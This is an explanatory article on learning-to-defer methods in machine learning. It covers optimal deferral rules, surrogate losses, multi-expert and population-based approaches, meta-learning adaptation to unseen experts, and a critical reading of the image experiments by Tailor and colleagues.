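# Learning to Defer to Experts Not Seen in Training

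## What does a deferral rule do, and why does a new expert break it?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either answers each case itself or hands it to an expert, who may be a radiologist, a content moderator or another AI model. The field grew out of older research on classifiers with a "reject" option, which abstain when they are unsure and incur a fixed penalty each time. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on how likely the expert is to get that case wrong. Most methods therefore need a record of the expert's past answers, and they fit the system to the particular people or models in that record. Since 2024, a smaller line of research has looked for deferral rules that also work with an unseen expert, meaning one who contributed no answers to the training data.

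### The best rule for one expert

An imaginary clinic photographs skin lesions and uses a system with two parts, a classifier and a rejector. The classifier turns a photograph into a probability for each possible diagnosis. For one patient, it gives 0.62 to a harmless mole, 0.30 to melanoma and 0.08 to a keratosis (a benign growth). The rejector determines whether the classifier's top diagnosis stands or the case goes to the expert, who is the dermatologist on duty. The dermatologist can feel the lesion or ask the patient how long it has been there, and so has information that the classifier lacks.

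Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rejector for this set-up. It defers when the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least the classifier's highest class probability. In symbols, with x for the case, Y for the correct answer and M for the expert's answer, it defers when

P(M = Y | x) ≥ the largest P(Y = y | x) over all classes y.

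If the classifier answers, the chance of a mistake is one minus its highest probability. If the expert answers, it is one minus the expert's chance of being right. The rule picks whichever has the smaller chance of a mistake. It treats all mistakes as equally serious and adds no penalty for consulting the expert. These assumptions rarely hold in a clinic, but both are easy to relax. For instance, if consulting the expert is treated as a tenth as bad as a mistake, the expert's chance of being right has to exceed the classifier's by at least 0.1. The rule also assumes that both probabilities are known, which is harder to relax. A real system has to estimate them from data, and there is usually less data about the expert.

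Suppose two doctors share the rota. Doctor A is right on 80% of images like this one, and doctor B on 50%. The classifier's chance of being right is 0.62, so the system should defer when A is on duty and keep the case when B is. Doctor B may still be the better dermatologist overall, but the rule depends only on the chance of a right answer on this image. If the clinic trained its system on A's answers and B takes over the shift, the system still defers, and the chance of a correct diagnosis is 0.50 instead of the classifier's 0.62. The opposite swap lowers accuracy more, because a system trained on B's answers keeps the case at 0.62 when deferring to A would give 0.80.

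A deferral rule may stop fitting a doctor within a single morning, even if the staff doesn't change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% by late morning.

### How training ties the rule to an expert

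Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps, each meant to reduce a loss. The natural loss here is the system's error count, which is the number of cases where the classifier or expert that answered was wrong. But a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so engineers can't use the error count to tell which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. They call a surrogate consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the rule that minimises it also minimises the number of errors.

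Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate was the first consistent one for deferral with more than two classes. Their idea was to treat "defer" as one more class. A network for K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, and a softmax (the usual function for turning scores into positive numbers that sum to one) converts these into p(1 | x), …, p(K | x) and p(defer | x). For a training case with correct answer y, the loss is

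−log p(y | x) − c · log p(defer | x),

where c is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes up the output for the correct diagnosis. The second pushes up the defer output, but only on cases that the expert got right. After training, the system defers when the defer output is at least as large as every class output.

Mozannar and Sontag also derived the values that these outputs approach. If the expert's chance of being right is a, each class output tends to the true class probability divided by 1 + a, and the defer output tends to a / (1 + a). For the lesion above and doctor A, these values are about 0.34 for the mole and 0.44 for deferring, so the system defers. Trained on doctor B's answers, the same network would tend to 0.41 for the mole and 0.33 for deferring, so the system would classify the lesion itself. Training builds the doctor's skill into the network's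 weights. When deciding, the network receives only the photograph, so its decision doesn't depend on which doctor is on duty.

Training can tie the classifier to the expert as well. The best classifier is the same for every expert only when the model is flexible enough to fit everything. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases, a classifier that can draw only straight boundaries, and an expert who handles the larger group perfectly. The best system fits the classifier to the smaller group and defers the larger group to the expert. If this expert leaves, the classifier is therefore weakest on the cases the expert used to take.

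Joint training is still attractive because it makes better use of scarce data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their combined system got 70.12% of cases right. A baseline that trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately, then compared their confidence, got 62.33%.

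### Several experts, one output each

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends the loss to J experts. The network has K + J outputs, one for each diagnosis and one for each expert, and the loss has a separate deferral term for each expert, which counts only on cases that expert got right. The best rule has the same form as with one expert. It defers to the expert most likely to be right on the case, unless the classifier is more likely to be right. Other work uses the same layout. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), for example, adds one label to the label set for each "pre-defined" expert.

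When doctor C joins the clinic, the model has no output for her. An engineer can add one, but its weights start at arbitrary values, and setting them requires collecting C's answers on many cases and training again. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared deferral methods on medical images, but could test this design only on the kinds of expert that training had covered. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), a theoretical treatment of deferral to a fixed set of experts, lists deferral to unseen experts as future work.

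The shared softmax causes problems even when no new expert arrives. All K + J outputs must sum to one, so each class output tends to the class probability divided by one plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. With doctor A alone, the lesion's top two diagnoses get outputs of 0.34 and 0.17. With ten doctors as good as A, they get 0.07 and 0.03, and a gap that small is much harder to learn from a finite training set. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that the classifier underfits as a result, meaning that it misses patterns in the data. When they increased the number of simulated dog specialists from 4 to 20 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the system's error rose from 42.74% to 48.00%, although every new specialist added knowledge. With real annotators on Chaoyang, a set of tissue images, going from two to eight raised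 the error from 1.32% to 3.35%.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shared sum. It keeps a softmax for the diagnoses and gives each expert a separate output between 0 and 1, which estimates that expert's chance of being right and does not depend on the others. In the experiments, this preserved the classifier's quality. But each output is tied to a named expert, so doctor C still has none.

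### What to do when a new expert arrives

The simplest response to a new expert is to retrain the system. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer to a Population* that a hospital would then need a different system when the shift changes and retraining when someone joins the staff. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) covers the case where the classifier stays fixed and only the rejector has to learn. This reduces the computing, but computing is probably not the main burden, because the new expert still has to answer enough cases for the rejector to learn from. One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used the expert's answers for 5,000 images, and they presented this as a setting with limited expert data.

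Retraining can also be continuous. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) updates the rule as cases come in and allows the pool of experts to change. The drawback is that such a system learns about a new expert by trying her on live cases.

The clinic can also treat the newcomer as an average doctor. It trains a single-expert rule on the pooled answers of many doctors and applies that rule to any newcomer, without collecting new data. For the lesion above, the average of A and B is 0.65, just over 0.62, so the rule defers to both of them, which is right for A but wrong for B. Tailor and colleagues tested this approach in a small simulation with three experts, who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The averaged rule behaved the same with each of them, so it sent too many cases to the worst and too few to the best. A rule that received information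 about the expert never deferred to the worst, and deferred to the best throughout the region where the classifier could only guess. Doctors in one clinic are unlikely to differ that much, and the more alike they are, the less accuracy is lost by averaging.

The remaining option is to give the rejector a description of the new expert. Its inputs are then the case and an expert representation, which is a set of numbers about whoever is on duty. Its weights store a way of using these numbers rather than one person's skill, and it compares the classifier's highest probability with the chance that this particular expert is right.

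The description could be as simple as years in practice and certificates held. More often it comes from a context set, a small collection of demonstrations, each made up of a past case, its correct answer and the expert's answer. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could produce one by diagnosing a few old cases as a warm-up before her shift. Their experiments used 50 to 140 demonstrations per expert. Methods differ in how they turn the context set into a description. Tailor and colleagues assume that the newcomer comes from the same population as the experts seen in training. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does without a trained rejector. To choose who should get the cases on which the classifier is unsure, its method uses a small assessment set for each expert.

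### How to measure a deferral rule

System accuracy is the share of all cases answered correctly, whether by the classifier or the expert. Expert accuracy on deferred cases is the share of those cases the expert gets right. It is easy to misread because it can rise while system accuracy falls. Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 lesions and defers 200 difficult ones. The doctor gets 170 of them right, or 85%, and the classifier gets 760 of the other 800 right, so system accuracy is 93%. A worse rejector might send the doctor 200 easy lesions instead. She then gets 196 right, or 98%, but the classifier is left with the difficult ones and gets only 700 of its 800 right, so system accuracy drops to 89.6%.

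Experts also have limited time, so many evaluations set a deferral budget, the largest share of cases that may be deferred. Under a budget, it matters how much better the expert is on a case, not only whether she is better. The lesion above has a margin of 0.18 with doctor A, so it should go to her before a case with a margin of 0.05. For past cases, where the classifier's and the expert's mistakes are both recorded, *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives a simple procedure that ranks the cases by how far the classifier's loss exceeds the expert's and defers from the top until the budget runs out. For new cases, the ranking has to use estimates, and Strong and colleagues use the gap between the defer output and the highest class output.

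Comparing methods at a single deferral budget can favor one over another, so Strong and colleagues vary the share of deferred cases from none to all and average each measure over the whole range. That range runs from the classifier's accuracy alone, with nothing deferred, to the expert's alone, with everything deferred, so the average gives a good deal of weight to budgets that no hospital would choose. A service with little expert time could average over a narrower range, such as 0 to 10% of cases.

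## What does it mean to defer to a population of experts?

A description of a new doctor helps only if doctors with similar descriptions tend to get similar cases right. Tailor and colleagues turn this idea into a model with two steps. The first draws an expert e from a population of experts. The second draws the expert's answer m, with probabilities that depend on the case x, the correct answer y and the expert:

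e ~ P(e), then m ~ P(m | x, y, e).

The population is a probability distribution over experts, so the first step can keep drawing experts without repeating one, and a newcomer is just the next draw. The second step depends on the correct answer because a dermatologist who can feel a lesion is more likely to call it melanoma if it is melanoma, even when the photograph would look the same either way.

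Tailor and colleagues argue that radiologists who might work at the same hospital have had similar training, so what a system learns from some of them should apply to others. Their examples of a change in expert include a radiologist filling in from a neighbouring hospital, a new member of staff and a known radiologist whose judgement has declined through illness. The last example fits their argument less well, because the training data may not include anyone in a similar state. The population also has to stay the same after training, and *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that existing methods can perform poorly when a new expert comes from outside it.

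The model also assumes that once the system has the photograph, knowing which doctor is on duty gives no further information about the diagnosis. Suppose the receptionist books patients with a family history of melanoma with the clinic's melanoma specialist. The same photograph is then more likely to show melanoma on the specialist's shift than on a colleague's, so the classifier's probabilities should change with the doctor too, but the model doesn't account for this.

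### One classifier for every expert

If the system knows the expert's abilities, the best rule is the single-expert rule with the expert added. It defers when

P(M = Y | x, e) ≥ the largest P(Y = y | x) over all classes y.

Only the left side depends on the expert. The network takes the expert as an input and has no separate output for each one, so it needs K + 1 outputs for K diagnoses, however many doctors the clinic employs.

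To train such a network, Tailor and colleagues need answers from one or more experts on each case, plus a representation z of each expert. Different cases can have answers from different experts, which suits a clinic where no doctor has read every image. The loss for one case is a sum over the experts who answered it:

Σ over e of [ −log p(y | x, z_e) − c_e · log p(defer | x, z_e) ],

where c_e is 1 if expert e got the case right and 0 otherwise. Each expert has a separate softmax, which combines K class scores with one defer score. The class scores g_y(x) depend on the photograph alone. The defer score g_defer(x, z_e) depends on the photograph and the expert.

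The best values of these scores take only a few lines to derive. Suppose for now that the representation identifies the expert completely, and write a_e for her chance of being right on this case. Averaged over the possible diagnoses and answers, her part of the loss is

−Σ over y of P(y | x) · log p(y | x, z_e) − a_e · log p(defer | x, z_e).

The class probabilities sum to one, so the weights in front of the logarithms sum to 1 + a_e. An expression of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight, which gives

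p(y | x, z_e) = P(y | x) / (1 + a_e) and p(defer | x, z_e) = a_e / (1 + a_e).

The softmax produces exactly these values when

g_y(x) = log P(y | x) and g_defer(x, z_e) = log a_e.

Adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so the loss determines the scores only up to a constant shared by all classes and all experts. The class scores don't depend on the expert. These scores minimize every expert's part of the loss at once, so one classifier can work for all experts without a tradeoff between them.

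For the skin lesion from the first section, the class scores are −0.48 for the mole, −1.20 for melanoma and −2.53 for the keratosis. Only the defer score depends on which doctor is on duty. Doctor A is right on 80% of such images and has a defer score of −0.22, which is higher than the mole's score, so the system defers. Doctor B is right on 50% and has a defer score of −0.69, so the system classifies the lesion as a mole instead of deferring.

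The appendix to the paper by Tailor and colleagues gives the denominators as 1 minus the expert's chance of being right. This must be a misprint for 1 plus that chance, because with doctor A on duty, the minus sign would make the mole's output 0.62 / 0.20 = 3.1, and a softmax output can't exceed 1. The plus sign also agrees with Mozannar and Sontag's single-expert derivation and its restatement in Verma and Nalisnick's *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022). The misprint doesn't affect the deferral rule, because all the outputs for one expert have the same denominator, so their order depends only on the numerators.

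Giving each expert a separate softmax also keeps the mole's output from shrinking as experts are added. With one output per expert, ten doctors as good as A reduce it to 0.07. Under the population loss it stays at 0.34, because each denominator contains only one doctor's chance of being right.

The argument for a single classifier assumes a model flexible enough to fit the true class probabilities. A less flexible classifier benefits from adapting to its expert, but class scores that depend only on the photograph can't adapt to each doctor. At best, they can favor the cases that most doctors in the population find difficult.

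### Deciding from a context set

In practice nobody hands the rejector an expert's true chance of being right. It gets a context set D, and several quite different experts could have given the answers in it. The best rule for this situation follows from comparing the two options again. If the classifier answers, the chance of a right answer is still its highest class probability. If the system defers, the chance is

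P(M = Y | x, D) = Σ over e of P(e | D) · P(M = Y | x, e).

This is an average over the experts compatible with the context set. By Bayes' rule, the weight P(e | D) is proportional to how common expert e is in the population, multiplied by the probability that she would have given the answers in D. The system should defer when the average is at least as large as the classifier's highest probability. The formula assumes that once an expert's abilities are known, her past answers give no further information about the new case.

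Similar results exist in meta-learning, the study of models that learn a new task from a few examples, called the context set. Each task corresponds to an expert in deferral. Maeda, Nakanishi and Koyama (2020), in *Meta Learning as Bayes Risk Minimization*, proved that the best predicted distribution for a new task is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the context set. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derived the corresponding average for squared error.

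The population loss leads to the same rule without anyone having to specify the population. When the representation comes from a context set, the loss averages over all the experts who could have produced that representation, and the best defer score is the logarithm of their average chance of being right. More experts share a cruder representation. If it records only years in practice, and doctors A and B have both practised for ten, they share a representation, and the best the rejector can do is use 0.65 for both. How well the rejector can distinguish experts therefore depends on the encoder, the part of the network that turns demonstrations into a representation.

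When the context set is empty, the weights P(e | D) are the population shares P(e), and the rule becomes the average-expert rule. Tailor and colleagues use it as their main baseline. To train it, they take the single-expert loss and replace c, which indicates whether the expert was right, with the fraction of experts who got the case right.

A trained network won't necessarily behave this way without a context set. When Tailor and colleagues replaced the context set with zeros on CIFAR-10, the classifier handled nearly 99% of cases. They consider this appropriate because not deferring is the safe choice when nothing is known about the expert. But not deferring is the best choice only if the average expert is worse than the classifier, and it's unclear whether that was true in this test. The paper gives the overlap probability, which sets how often the simulated experts are right outside their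 speciality, as 0.95, but calls this the most diverse setting, which elsewhere in the paper means 0.1. At 0.1, the average expert is right on about 27% of images, so it makes sense for the classifier to handle nearly every case. At 0.95, the average expert is right on about 96%, and the average-expert rule would defer whenever the classifier's highest probability was lower than that.

The network never received an empty context set during training, so the loss did not constrain how it handled one. Leaving some context sets empty during training should teach it the average-expert rule, but Tailor and colleagues suggest keeping a second system for the average expert instead.

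### What averaging costs

Suppose three experts are equally likely to be available for a case, and they are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The classifier has a 50% chance of being right on this case. The average expert is right with probability (0.01 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.587, which is above 0.50, so the average-expert rule always defers and is right 58.7% of the time. A rule that accounts for which expert is available also defers to the two better experts, but uses the classifier when the worst one is available. This change alone raises accuracy to (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.75.

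Even one demonstration recovers most of the lost accuracy. Suppose the expert has answered one past case, and she is as accurate on that case as on the new one. If she got it right, Bayes' rule puts nearly all the probability on the two good experts, and her expected chance of getting the new case right is 0.876. If she got it wrong, that chance falls to 0.175. Deferring after a right answer and keeping the case after a wrong one gives an accuracy of 0.721. The table compares this with the clinic's doctors A and B, assuming each is on duty half the time.

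| Experts' chances of being right | Classifier's chance | Average-expert rule | After one demonstration | Expert known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.80 and 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.587 | 0.721 | 0.750 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.710 |

One demonstration closes about four-fifths of the gap in the first row but only a fifth in the second. This is because a single mistake is strong evidence of an expert who is right 1% of the time, but weak evidence that the doctor is B rather than A, since A also gets one case in five wrong. Nobody in a real clinic is wrong 99% of the time, so the second row is probably more realistic.

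Averaging over experts doesn't always reduce accuracy, even when the experts differ widely. If three experts were right 55%, 80% and 95% of the time and the classifier 50% of the time, the average-expert rule would correctly defer to all three. Knowing the expert improves accuracy on a case only when some experts in the population are better than the classifier on it and others are worse.

The first row of the table corresponds to the hard region in the two-dimensional simulation by Tailor and colleagues. Cases were points on a plane, drawn from three tight clusters. Two clusters each contained a single class. The third, the hard region, was an even mixture of both classes, so no classifier could do better than chance there. Each expert had the accuracy given above across the whole plane. The system used a linear classifier, 6,000 training cases and context sets of 60 demonstrations. Sixty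 demonstrations are more than enough to tell the 1% expert from the other two.

The adaptive system matched the best rule with both the worst and the best expert. The learned average rule, as the first section described, deferred too much to the worst expert and too little to the best. Averaging explains only the first error. Since 0.587 is more than 0.50, a perfect average-expert rule would have sent the entire mixed cluster to any available expert, including the best. The under-deferral must therefore come from imperfect training, perhaps because the margin of 0.087 is small and the classifier was linear.

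If the three clusters are equally common, the ideal rules get 86.2% of all cases right with averaging and 91.7% with adaptation, a smaller gap than in the mixed cluster alone. Tailor and colleagues built only three experts for this simulation, so it demonstrates switching between them but not transfer to a fourth.

### What the consistency proof covers

Tailor and colleagues prove that their population loss is consistent by adapting Verma and colleagues' proof for a fixed list of experts. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes this type of consistency as a guarantee about minimisers over all measurable functions, which include practically any function one could define. Like the earlier guarantees, it also assumes unlimited data. Real networks can represent only some of these functions, and they are trained on limited data.

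An experiment by Mozannar and Sontag shows how much the choice of functions can matter. They put an adjustable weight on the classifier's term for cases the expert gets right. A weight of one gives the consistent loss, and Verma and Nalisnick note that any other value makes it inconsistent. In 200 simulated problems with linear models, a weight of zero beat a baseline of separately trained models by 6.39 percentage points on average, while the consistent loss only matched the baseline. A weight of zero let the linear classifier ignore cases the expert could handle and use its limited capacity on the others.

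Large networks can also finish training some way from the minimum of the loss. At the minimum of the single-expert loss, the defer output is a / (1 + a), where a is the expert's chance of being right, so it can't exceed one half even for a perfect expert. Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. The defer output was above one half on 39.4% of the test images, which implies that the expert's chance of being right is greater than 1. Such estimates can still produce correct decisions, because only the order of the outputs matters. They are less suitable for ranking cases under a deferral budget, where the size of the expert's advantage matters too. Verma and Nalisnick propose a one-vs-all loss in which the expert's output always lies between 0 and 1, and Tailor and colleagues extend it to populations.

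The proof for populations also treats each expert's representation as a fixed constant, so it doesn't show that a network can learn a good representation from demonstrations, or that 50 demonstrations contain enough information for one.

Minimising the loss over all possible functions leaves the defer score for unseen experts undetermined. If the training data cover ten experts, the loss determines the score only at their ten representations, and a function that minimises it can take any values elsewhere. Only training on the whole population would remove this freedom. A real network can generalise to an eleventh expert because it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Relying on this tendency is reasonable, but the consistency proof does not use it and gives no bound on the error with a new expert.

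Existing bounds apply to experts who contributed to the training data. For two-class problems with a single expert, Mozannar and Sontag bound how far the system with the fewest training errors can fall short of the best one in its family. With 5,000 cases and 95% confidence, one term of their bound is 3.8 percentage points, and other terms grow with the flexibility of the classifier and the rejector. For a fixed pool of experts, Montreuil and colleagues bound the error that remains when training stops short of the minimum. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) also assumes a fixed list of experts, and shows that a two-stage method reaches zero error if some classifier and rejector in the chosen families can.

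Wakayama and Suzuki prove a result closer to what an unseen expert requires, although it applies to a simplified transformer that predicts numbers, not to deferral. They split the error on a new task into the model's distance from the best possible predictor and the uncertainty that remains after seeing the context set. Their bound on the first part contains one term that shrinks as the total number of training examples grows and another, proportional to 1/N, that shrinks only as the number of training tasks N grows. If a similar bound held for deferral, N would be the number of experts in the training data, so reducing the second term would require more experts, not more answers from the same ones. However, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that expert labels on this scale are often too expensive to collect. In their image experiments, Tailor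 and colleagues trained on ten simulated experts.

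## How can a model adapt to an expert from a few demonstrations?

The population loss doesn't specify how a network should turn a handful of demonstrations into a deferral decision. Tailor and colleagues used methods from meta-learning, treating each expert as a task. During training, the model receives context sets from many experts and learns to make good deferral decisions on other cases that the same experts answered. It learns how experts in the population differ, so it needs less evidence about a new expert.

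Suppose experts sort photographs into ten classes, and each is perfect on one class and right 19% of the time on the other nine. A new expert labels two cats correctly. Two answers would be weak evidence without knowledge of the population, but with it, Bayes' rule raises the probability that cats are her speciality from 0.10 to 0.75. A third correct cat raises it to 0.94, while a single mistake on a cat would rule out cats as her speciality. The same knowledge would be misleading if she were actually right 80% of the time on every class, because three correct cats would suggest that she is usually wrong about dogs.

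Tailor and colleagues tried four methods. Two of them, fine-tuning and a variant called MAML, change the network's weights for each new expert. The other two, a set encoder and a version of it with attention, keep the weights fixed and take the expert's demonstrations as input.

### Fine-tuning the average-expert model

Fine-tuning begins with the average-expert model, trained on the pooled answers of many experts. When a new expert arrives, the system takes a few steps of gradient descent on her context set, using the ordinary deferral loss. For one demonstration, the slope of that loss with respect to the defer score is

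(1 + c) · p(defer | x) − c,

where c is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. Gradient descent moves the score against the slope. A wrong answer always lowers the defer score, and a right answer raises it as long as the defer output is below one half.

For the skin lesion, the average of doctors A and B is 0.65, so the defer output starts at 0.65 / 1.65 = 0.39 and the system wrongly defers to B. Suppose B's context set consists of lesions just like this one, half of them answered correctly, and fine-tuning can change only a constant added to the defer score. The average slope is then 0.09, so with a step size of 0.1, each step lowers the defer score by a little under 0.01. The defer score starts about 0.05 above the mole score, so the system needs six steps before it classifies the lesion itself.

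Real fine-tuning changes many weights at once and can move faster, but the number of steps still matters. Too few steps leave the system fitted mostly to the average expert, and too many make it overfit to chance patterns in the 50 answers. Tailor and colleagues chose among 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps using validation loss, and updated only the last layers of the classifier and the rejector. The reason for updating the classifier's layer is not obvious, since the best classifier is the same for every expert if the model is flexible enough.

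### Practising the fine-tuning during training

Training an average-expert model doesn't prepare it for fine-tuning, so model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) simulates fine-tuning at every training step. For each training expert, MAML copies the rejector's weights and improves the copy with a few gradient steps on that expert's context set. It then measures the population loss on other cases, using each expert's adapted copy, and updates the original weights to reduce this loss. Training therefore selects starting weights that work well after adaptation, even if they work poorly before it.

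The method had problems with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales the numbers inside the network by their mean and spread over a batch of images. The original version of MAML computes these statistics from the current batch even after training, so it needs test images to arrive in batches. A deferral system gets one case at a time, and MAML performed poorly in this set-up. Tailor and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which needs no batch. They made the same change in the other methods for a fair comparison, and this lowered classifier accuracy. Training was also unstable on traffic signs when the experts were fairly alike, and Tailor and colleagues had to retune the method with a smaller step size.

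With the new normalisation, MAML consistently had higher expert accuracy on deferred cases than plain fine-tuning and the average-expert model, so simulating the adaptation seems to help. The set encoder remained competitive with MAML, especially when experts differed less. MAML also had higher system accuracy, but Tailor and colleagues attribute most of that gain to a better classifier, so the gain is weak evidence of better adaptation. They found it hard to balance the classifier against the rejector and used plain fine-tuning in their main experiments.

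### Averaging the demonstrations

The set encoder turns the whole context set into one expert representation. For each demonstration, the base network (the large image network that the classifier also uses) converts the image into a list of features. Two small layers convert the correct answer and the expert's answer into 128 numbers each. A further network, γ, combines all of this into 128 numbers that describe the demonstration. The expert representation is the mean over the B demonstrations:

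ψ = (1/B) · [γ(d₁) + γ(d₂) + … + γ(d_B)].

The rejector receives ψ together with the features of the current image and produces the defer score. ψ doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations and has the same length however many there are. Tailor and colleagues took this design from neural processes, a family of networks that make predictions from a context set. Training fits γ, the rejector, and the classifier together. Adapting to a new expert then requires only a pass through the network, with no gradient steps.

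A mean can hold a good deal of information about an expert's skills. Suppose γ puts a 1 in one position when the image is a cat, a 1 in a second position when the expert also classified that cat correctly, and 0s otherwise. After averaging, the first position holds the share of demonstrations that were cats, and the second holds the share that were cats she got right. Dividing the second by the first gives her accuracy on cats. With two positions per class, 20 of the 128 numbers could record her accuracy on all ten classes. However, the encoder learns what to store during training, and it may store something quite different, including clues to which of the training experts she resembles.

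### Giving more weight to similar cases

A plain mean weights all demonstrations equally. If an expert is poor overall but good with images like the current one, her relevant answers are a small part of the average. Cross-attention addresses this by computing a new average for each case that gives more weight to similar demonstrations.

Tailor and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. The numbers here are invented, but the steps follow their design. Suppose the classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.70, and the expert's context set has four demonstrations: two cars she got right, and a horse and a ship she got wrong.

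1. The base network computes features for the new photograph and for the four old ones.
2. The encoder turns each demonstration into a vector, as before. A self-attention layer then adjusts each vector in light of the other three.
3. The cross-attention layer scores each demonstration for its similarity to the new photograph. Say the two cars score 2, and the horse and ship score 0.
4. A softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.44 for each car and 0.06 for each of the other two.
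5. The weighted average of the four vectors is the expert representation for this photograph.
6. The rejector combines the representation with the photograph's features to produce the defer score, and the system compares this with the class scores.

If each vector held a single number, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the plain mean would be 0.50 and the weighted average 0.88. Only the weighted average is above the classifier's 0.70, so only the attention version would defer. The actual network uses 128 numbers per demonstration and eight parallel sets of attention weights.

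A plain encoder can already record accuracy per class, so attention should help most when an expert's accuracy varies within a class. Tailor and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, grouping its 100 classes of photographs into 20 superclasses of five subclasses each. The system had to predict the superclass. Each simulated expert was assigned four superclasses and was always right on three of the five subclasses in each. On the other two, the expert was right with the overlap probability and otherwise guessed among the 20 superclasses.

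The large carnivores superclass contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. An expert might classify all bears, lions and tigers correctly but, at an overlap probability of 0.1, only about 15% of leopards and wolves. Her average accuracy on large carnivores is then about 66%, which doesn't match her accuracy on any of the five animals. The context set doesn't name the subclasses, so the system has to infer them from the images.

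Attention performed better than the plain set encoder here, and beat fine-tuning by a wider margin. The task was hard for any method because each context set had only 100 demonstrations for 100 subclasses. If the demonstrations are drawn at random and the subclasses are equally common, more than a third of the subclasses don't appear in a given context set, so attention has no close match for inputs from those subclasses.

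### The main image experiments

For the main comparison, Tailor and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of German traffic signs, and HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesion images. They simulated ten training experts for each dataset. Each expert was always right on her speciality. On any other class, she was right with the overlap probability, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.95, and otherwise picked a class at random.

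| Images | Classes | Classes in each speciality | Context set | Average demonstrations per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 5 | 50 | 1.2 |
| HAM10000 | 7 | 1 | 140 | 20 |

At an overlap probability of 0.1, both fine-tuning and the set encoder chose cases for the expert better than the average-expert model did, which raised system accuracy. The set encoder gained more than fine-tuning did. These gains shrank as the overlap probability rose. At 0.1, a CIFAR-10 expert is right on every image in her speciality and on 19% of the others, because a random guess is sometimes right. At 0.95, she is right on about 96% of the others, so there is little left to learn about her and the average-expert rule is nearly the best possible.

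The gains in expert accuracy on deferred cases look much larger than the gains in system accuracy. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 88% of images in every class. At an overlap probability of 0.1, the expert is useful mainly on her own class, which is a tenth of the images. Deferring exactly those images to her would raise accuracy on them by 12 percentage points but system accuracy by only 1.2 points. Expert accuracy on deferred images would be 100%, compared with 27% if images were sent to her at random.

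The benefit also varied more than the main results suggest. When Tailor and colleagues limited the share of cases that could go to an expert (the budget), fine-tuning stayed competitive with the average-expert model over a range of budgets and overlap probabilities. The set encoder did too on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs and HAM10000 it did so only at an overlap probability of 0.1. At 0.4 and 0.8, its results depended more on the budget. A clinic whose doctors have similar skills and little spare time might therefore do no better with a set encoder than with the simpler average-expert model.

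The choice of loss seems to matter less. Tailor and colleagues repeated the comparison using the one-vs-all loss, and both adaptive methods again raised expert accuracy on deferred cases. System accuracy also rose, except on CIFAR-10 at an overlap probability of 0.2.

### How new were the new experts?

These experiments are weaker evidence of generalisation than the phrase "never-before-seen experts" in the paper implies. Tailor and colleagues evaluated the method with five of the ten experts whose answers were in the training data and five new ones, drawing one of these ten at random for each test image. The published accuracies pool the two groups, so a method that worked well with the familiar experts and less well with the new ones could still beat the baseline.

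Many of the new experts were probably copies of old ones. On HAM10000, an expert's speciality is one of seven classes, and all experts have the same accuracy outside it. Two experts with the same speciality therefore behave identically, apart from chance. If specialities are drawn independently, the probability that a new expert's speciality already occurred among the ten training experts is

1 − (6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79.

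On that assumption, only about one of the ten evaluation experts would have a profile new to the system. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 0.65, or about two new profiles in ten. The system still had to identify each expert's profile from the context set, which does test adaptation. But a system could pass most of this test by memorising the training profiles and matching each new expert to one of them.

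The traffic-sign task comes closer to testing transfer. There are 962,598 ways to choose five specialities from 43 classes, so a new expert almost certainly has a new combination. But 50 random demonstrations would miss about 13 of the 43 classes even if all were equally common, and the system has to estimate the expert's skill on those. With only ten training experts, it could match the specialities that appear in the demonstrations to one of those experts and fill in the rest from that expert's profile. This works for the five familiar experts but fails for the five new ones. Separate results for the two groups would show whether the system does this, but Tailor and colleagues don't report them.

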